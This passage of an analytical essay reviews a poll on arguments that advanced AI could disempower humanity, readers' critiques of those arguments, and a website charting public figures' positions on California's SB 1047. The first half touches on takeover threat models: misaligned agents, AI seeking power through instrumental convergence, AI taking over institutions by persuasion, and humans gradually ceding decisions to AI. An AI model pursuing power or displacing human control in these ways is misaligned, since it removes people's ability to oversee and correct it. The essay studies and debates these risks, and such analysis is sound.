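Grace and Young also tried the arguments on about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls this a "small and scrappy poll". Participants gave their p(doom), defined here as the chance that very advanced AI causes human extinction or substantially disempowers humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave their p(doom) again.

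In the first round, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their p(doom) after reading the arguments, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. Grace and Young came to think that more people lowered it than raised it because counterarguments were printed under each argument. They removed the counterarguments for the main round, in which 20% of participants raised their p(doom) and 15% lowered it. People also gave substantially lower initial answers when they chose between buttons showing ranges. Young thinks this was because buttons for "<1%" and "1-5%" made low answers seem more socially acceptable.

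The oddest result came from a control, in which some participants read an "argument" for danger that only described how AI might contribute to music production. It ranked third of the eleven for being compelling, but third from last for raising p(doom). LessWrong readers would probably have noticed that it had nothing to do with danger. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with any poll that asks only whether people find an argument compelling.

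Human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed raised p(doom) the most, ahead of the arguments about dangerous new agents. This is awkward for people who campaign on AI risk, because competent non-aligned agents is one of the arguments they use most. Expert opinion did worst again. One reader suggested that it may have lowered participants' estimates because they were told that experts gave about 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. The ranking is weak evidence, because only about 45 people saw each argument if the 500 participants were evenly divided.

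### Missing arguments, corporations and remedies

One LessWrong reader who was worried about AI didn't think any of the ten arguments explained why very well, and voted for "you're not done finding arguments". When someone asked what was missing, the reader's answers included AI that improves itself, AI persuasive enough to take over institutions, and recent progress that had surprised people. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and power. The long wiki version of the argument from agents covers self-improvement and instrumental convergence. The short version leaves them out, and without them it is hard to see why an AI with slightly wrong goals would do anything drastic.

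The dispute about corporations goes back to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (Grace, 2022). The essay described corporations as powerful systems that seek power and pursue goals not aligned with humanity's, but whose problems people can keep under control. If the premises about AI are also true of corporations, and corporations haven't ended the world, the argument for AI risk must be missing a step.

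A LessWrong reader answered that some corporations plainly could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. The reader cited, among other evidence, Exxon's suppression of its own climate research and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed 3,787 people. Another commenter asked for a p(doom) from corporations, but the reader wasn't confident enough to give one.

The exchange got more useful when somebody asked what keeps corporations in check, and whether it would work on AI. The reader named monitoring, incentives and penalties. These get weaker as the organisations they constrain spend more on finding loopholes. Multinationals already hire teams of accountants to reduce their taxes, and an organisation with general AI could put far more intelligence into the search. This is a specific reason the record of corporations could be a poor guide to AI, although governments could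 use AI to close loopholes too.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are a better example than corporations. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, so they are a better guide to what the most powerful AIs might do. Governments also have a less reassuring record than corporations, since they built the nuclear arsenals. (One of the LessWrong reader's "corporate" disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, was a government agency's.)

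Another complaint, from a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, was that a taxonomy is valid only if people can use it. The commenter expected at least a word on how remedies differ between the types of risk. Grace and Young don't provide this, but some of their categories do imply different remedies, and these can conflict. Making AI reliably obedient would remove much of the danger from non-aligned agents, but it wouldn't reduce human non-alignment and might make it worse, because an obedient AI is more useful to someone trying to seize power. Restricting access to AI would help with catastrophic tools but leave power with whoever kept access. No particular remedy follows from the arguments from large impacts and expert opinion.

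### Ten counter-arguments

Some readers thought the list was unfair to sceptics. One LessWrong reader called the counterarguments consistently bad and suspected that Grace and Young hadn't been talking to good critics. This reader answered the argument from multi-agent dynamics by proposing that AI could make treaties easier to enforce. For example, an AI inspector with an open design could sit inside each country's weapons laboratories and report violations without leaking other secrets.

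An AI researcher and self-described "mild-AI-worrier" wrote a fuller reply, *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, which answers every argument. The researcher accepts that the risk is real but thinks it is far enough away that work on both capabilities and safety should continue.

The post's best point is that AI needs to be only as aligned as it is powerful. A chatbot that can't take actions won't destroy the world, however bad its goals are. Systems are also more useful when they do what people want, so buyers will favour alignment along with competence. But Young allows that this may be only surface alignment. That is a large concession, because customers can reward good behaviour they observe but can't easily tell whether a system would still behave well if it had much more power.

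The researcher also objects that several of the arguments treat AI as a multiplier for whatever people already do. The same case could be made against electricity, and people who can't handle a new superweapon discovered with AI probably couldn't handle one discovered without it. This is a fair criticism of the argument from large impacts, but a weaker one of the argument from catastrophic tools, because getting several such weapons in one decade would leave much less time to prepare than getting them over a century.

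The researcher completely agrees with the argument from competent non-aligned agents, but thinks such AI is unlikely "in the foreseeable future, with the current paradigms". A commenter asked whether that meant three years or a thousand, and pointed out that few people had heard of large language models in 2018. Another commenter compared the post to saying on 5 March 2020 that it was fine to go out for drinks. The researcher replied that people could have said the same at any earlier point on the curve, and that pausing computer science in the 1950s would have been a mistake.

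This is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide when a pause would stop being a mistake. An argument that holds only "for now" needs a way to tell when it no longer holds, and the post doesn't include one. AI agents have become much more capable since 2024, so the omission matters more now.

One argument is that humanity could lose control to superior decision-makers. The researcher doubts that humanity controls its future even today, since nobody steers the mess of conflicting incentives. One commenter agreed and thought this made things worse. Suppose a chief executive overrules an AI adviser and turns out to be wrong. Shareholders care about results, not the executive's pride, so they will trust the AI a little more each time this happens. Competition would push other companies the same way, until AI was making most of the decisions and people had little recourse against the harmful side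 effects.

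## Charting disagreement over a California AI bill

*A new process for mapping discussions* (Young, 2024) describes FindingConsensus.AI, a website that shows how public figures and organisations would probably answer a set of questions, estimated from their public statements. Young and his colleagues chose whom to include, whereas the polls on the ten arguments recorded the opinions of whoever chose to vote. Young published the essay in Predictive Text, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The site's first questions were about SB 1047, a Californian AI bill.

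The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, which it called "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and over $100 million of computing power. A model made by further training a covered model also counted if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of computing power. Developers would have had to secure their models, be able to shut them down fully, publish a safety protocol and hire an outside auditor every year. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

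### From statements to a chart

Each chart on the site begins with one question and some context. Young's team reads what a public figure has said about the bill, guesses how that person would answer, and places them on the chart. Visitors can click through the quotes, which start in a random order. Anyone who thinks the site has misquoted them can contact Young to correct it.

He thinks a specific question helps because general arguments about the bill were repetitive. Some people loved the bill and others hated it, and it was often hard to see why. After reading the statements, he concluded that people disagreed about whether the bill would reduce large risks from AI, whether it would hamstring the industry, whether it would cover many models, and whether it would in effect ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

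Turning a statement into an answer can take a lot of judgement. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its harms, but that it was still wary of overly broad enforcement and extensive reporting requirements. That is a mild yes on whether the bill would do more good than harm, but it is much less informative about whether the bill would hamstring the industry. A company could write the same letter if it expected big benefits and substantial harm, or modest benefits and hardly any harm. One careful reader might put Anthropic at 10% on the hamstringing question and another at 40%.

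Young has also tried this on his shortform page, where he shared a large spreadsheet of experts' opinions on AI with percentages he had inferred from them. He guessed that some people would disagree with his percentages and asked for criticism.

### How many companies?

The essay's main example is the question of how many companies the bill would affect. Young chose it because it looks like a plain matter of fact. He wrote that the number would be known in 2029, yet some people were confident it would be no more than ten and others were just as confident it would be higher.

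Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, was in the second group. He thought the bill would almost certainly cover models from more than ten companies in 2029, because it wasn't only about language models and because "we really have no idea" how anyone would calculate the training cost in practice.

The final text supports the first reason, since its definition of a covered model applies to any kind of AI. A company training a very large model for video or drug design could be included. The text also partly answers the second. Developers must use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a company couldn't avoid coverage by owning its chips and running them cheaply. But developers assess the cost themselves, the assessment only has to be reasonable, and the definition doesn't specify whether failed training runs count.

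Even the choice of price could decide whether the bill covers a model. Suppose a company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, on chips that each manage 400 trillion operations per second in practice. Training takes about 69 million hours of chip time, which costs $139 million at $2 an hour but $97 million at $1.40. The model is covered only at the higher price. Further training has a lower threshold. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, so a company could come under the bill without training a large model from scratch.

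Young suggests asking people whether they expect a strict or a loose definition of training cost. He also expects all the disagreements on the site to come from "very different models of the world", but Ball's second reason is a poor example. Two people could agree about the future of the AI industry and still give different answers because they read one clause differently. The legislature could settle that by rewriting the clause. This makes Young's question more useful in one way, because it separates a drafting problem from a dispute about AI.

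The question also varies. Young introduces it as a question about the number of companies, but later describes it as the number of models the bill would cover in the next five years. Ball's answer is about companies in 2029 alone. If four companies each released three covered models during those five years, the answer would be 12 if counting models and four if counting companies. Some of the spread on the chart could come from people answering different questions, especially since most of them hadn't seen the question when they made their statements.

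The chart leaves out the deepest disagreement with Ball, which is about whether policy should be based on guesses about AI. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball conceded that if the feared dangers were real, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms", but he didn't think they were real yet. He argued that policy should respond to known facts rather than anyone's guesses, including his own, about a technology whose path is radically uncertain. Young's site is a collection of such guesses, so someone who agrees with Ball could accept every estimate on it and still think that none of them was a good enough reason to pass a law.

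### The defence of guessing

Young calls himself "a staunch defender of guessing" and asks whether he has gone too far this time. He argues that public figures talk about AI constantly, so their views are often clear even when they have never answered the exact question. A site that required a direct quote for every answer would leave out people whose opinions are well known.

Young's example is a16z, a venture capital firm that opposed SB 1047. The firm had said the bill would damage the ecosystem of AI companies and might drive some out of San Francisco. Young thinks it is reasonable to chart this as a belief that the bill would almost certainly hamstring the industry, even without a perfect quote.

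This is a fair summary of the firm's public position, but the firm was campaigning against the bill and had an incentive to exaggerate the damage. Its partners may privately have thought serious damage was only fairly likely. Young believes some of the bill's opponents were arguing in bad faith. If he is right, the chart shows what those people wanted others to believe, which could be quite different from what they believed themselves.

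Young decided not to guess the views of organisations that have said nothing specific, though he is tempted to estimate them from a base rate, such as the typical view of similar organisations. Doing so would remove an advantage that vague organisations have, because they can currently support or oppose a bill without making any claim that others could check. But he thinks readers wouldn't expect completely guessed positions, and the site needs readers to regard it as legitimate.

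Young admits that he may still get people's views wrong, and that it would be bad to mislead readers about them. He accepts corrections and tries to make clear that the positions are estimates. If a journalist repeats one without saying so, Young considers that the journalist's error, but he still worries about it. The warning is easily lost because anyone can share a screenshot of the chart without it. Corrections are probably the better safeguard, partly because they require people to say what they do think. Several people were happy to tweet quotes specifically for the site, and these replaced Young's guesses about their views.

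### Saving the progress of an argument

The website is one part of a bigger proposal. Young compares public arguments to the film *50 First Dates*, in which Adam Sandler's character gets better each day at courting a woman who forgets him every night. Young thinks the public is like the woman, because people keep having the same argument about AI or politics, forget any progress they made, and either leave or get angrier.

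He would prefer arguments to work like a video game with checkpoints, where a player who fails restarts from the last checkpoint instead of the beginning. People would have part of a discussion, record what they had settled, and make that record common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. The next discussion would start from there. Over time people would drop the points everyone agreed were unimportant and concentrate on the rest, and he hopes they would eventually reach deals.

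He sees other tools as part of the same process. Polls could record people's positions, which others could publicise later. Viewpoints.xyz, the web version of his opinion tool, could help find solutions that both sides accept. Prediction markets could let people make deals across a disagreement. For example, suppose a supporter of the bill sees a 10% chance that it will cover more than ten companies, and an opponent sees a 90% chance. The opponent can buy a contract from the supporter for 50 cents that pays $1 if the bill does cover more than ten, and each expects to gain 40 cents. The opponent would also get some compensation if the bill turned out as broad as they feared. The same disagreement could produce a political deal, in which some of the duties lapse if the bill covers more than ten companies. The supporter would expect to give up very little, while the opponent would see the deal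 as a valuable protection.

Young thought the debate about SB 1047 was poor but the legislative process was pretty good. Legislators rewrote the bill several times, and in his view they removed several things opponents hated while keeping most of what supporters liked. He says the changes raised the threshold for covered models, clarified the rules on open source, and removed the government team the bill would have created. He wants people to bargain like this routinely, by saying they oppose one version of a proposal but would support another.

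His point about the government team needs a qualification. Earlier drafts would have set up a new division inside a state agency to issue guidance and receive developers' certifications, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The amendments dropped the division, but the final bill still created a Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve any change to the definition of a covered model. People who opposed the bill because they didn't want a new AI regulator therefore got only part of what they asked for.

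Young softly supported the bill. Working on the site made it easier for him to sympathise with some of the bill's opponents, because he agrees that a lot of regulation is bad and that governments too rarely repeal it. If he didn't think the risks were so high, he wouldn't want heavy regulation of a new industry either. A year later he had lowered his p(doom) to about 1%. By his reasoning, this weakens the case for such a bill, but he never says how high the risk would have to be to justify one.

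### What the chart leaves out

One LessWrong reader reasonably objected that the essay had the wrong title, because the site maps beliefs, not discussions. The chart shows people's positions, but a checkpoint should also record which points they have settled and why. Ball's reasons are more useful for this than his position on the chart, because they suggest what to discuss next.

The same reader was willing to defer to opinion polls, and had stopped opposing nuclear power after learning that most scientists supported it. But the sample on Young's site was much smaller and less representative than a poll of scientists. Its critics of SB 1047 were "the usual suspects", most of whom the reader had little respect for. The chart was therefore unlikely to change this reader's mind, and another LessWrong user who already followed the subject closely said much the same. Both thought it might be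 more useful to others, such as journalists or policy staff.

The chart has nearly the opposite problem for newcomers. The first reader thought that someone who cared about AI safety but had never heard of the bill would see that all the AI safety people supported it and conclude that it was good. Young says he often defers to figures he trusts, so he may not mind this. But two newcomers who trust different people could disagree more after looking at the same chart than they did before.

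On the Effective Altruism Forum, Chris Leong said he would let public figures opt out. Young asked in reply whether they should also be able to opt out of being written about in articles. The comparison works better for quotes than for estimates, because articles don't usually assign people positions on questions they never answered. But an opt-out could mislead readers about the range of opinion, because the people most likely to use it might be those who benefit from being vague.

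Young found legitimacy "thorny". People were wary of letting him make too many editorial decisions when he summarised somebody's views, and he struggled to find methods that all sides considered fair. The choice of figures and questions matters too. A chart about whether the bill would "hamstring" the industry might look quite different from one about whether it would raise companies' costs by more than 1%.

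Another forum user proposed having a language model sort statements by topic and judge their tone, with a person approving the results. That would save time, but tone is a poor guide to how someone would answer a specific question. An enthusiastic supporter of the bill and a furious opponent might both think it would cover three companies.

Young didn't think the site was clearly valuable yet. It wasn't getting thousands of visits a day, and only one journalist had told him this kind of site was useful. An organisation he didn't have permission to name had paid for most of the work because it wanted the tool for something else, and he reused it when that plan fell through. He was still disappointed by the response on LessWrong, where the essay got far less approval than one he had written about dealing with journalists. He suspected that readers preferred lively theories to dry reports of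 things people had built. A reader's simpler explanation was that the essay hadn't made clear how it might be useful to them.

### The veto and the question about 2029

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed the final version the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Effective Altruism Forum copy of Young's essay is dated the following morning, but he still discusses the bill's chances of passing, so he probably wrote it before the veto.

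He guessed that the amendments had made the bill more likely to pass. The veto doesn't prove him wrong, since an increase from, say, a 20% chance to 40% would still have left the bill more likely to fail than pass. The amendments may well have helped in the legislature, and they brought Anthropic close to supporting the bill.

They did not address the governor's main stated objection. Newsom wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to be based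 on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

If the amendments raised the threshold for covered models, as Young says, they slightly strengthened the objection that size is the wrong test, because a concession that pleased small companies left even more models outside the bill. None of the four disagreements Young found is about the choice of test. The closest is about whether the bill would reduce large risks, but someone could believe it would and still think the test was badly chosen. The site could have shown disagreement about the test only if someone had asked about it.

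The veto also left the question about 2029 without an answer. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, so it will never cover any companies, and a prediction market on the number would normally cancel its trades. Counting the companies that meet the original definition in 2029 might not give the number the law would have covered. From 2027 a state agency could have replaced the 10^26 figure with one of its own, and nobody knows what it would have chosen. Companies might also have kept some models just below the threshold to avoid the duties. Young could have made the question clearer by asking for a conditional forecast, which applies only if the bill becomes law, but it still wouldn't have an answer.

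### SB 53 and the state of the site

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). It mostly sets out what developers must disclose. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require them to be able to shut a model down, according to an analysis written for the California Assembly (2025) while the bill was pending. According to a further Assembly analysis, legislators later addressed opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

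The new law, SB 53, still applies only to models trained with a lot of computing power, so Newsom's objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive on its own. The law's lighter duties probably mattered more than his veto message suggests. During the bargaining that led to SB 53, opponents made specific objections and legislators changed the text in response, which looks a lot like what Young wanted. There is no evidence that his site contributed to it.

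It isn't clear whether anyone still maintains FindingConsensus.AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Finding Consensus*, names Young and Robert Gordon as the site's founders and describes the site as a display of expert opinion on SB 1047. The directory last modified the entry on 2 May 2026, but that doesn't show when the site itself was last updated, and the description doesn't mention SB 53 or any other newer subject.
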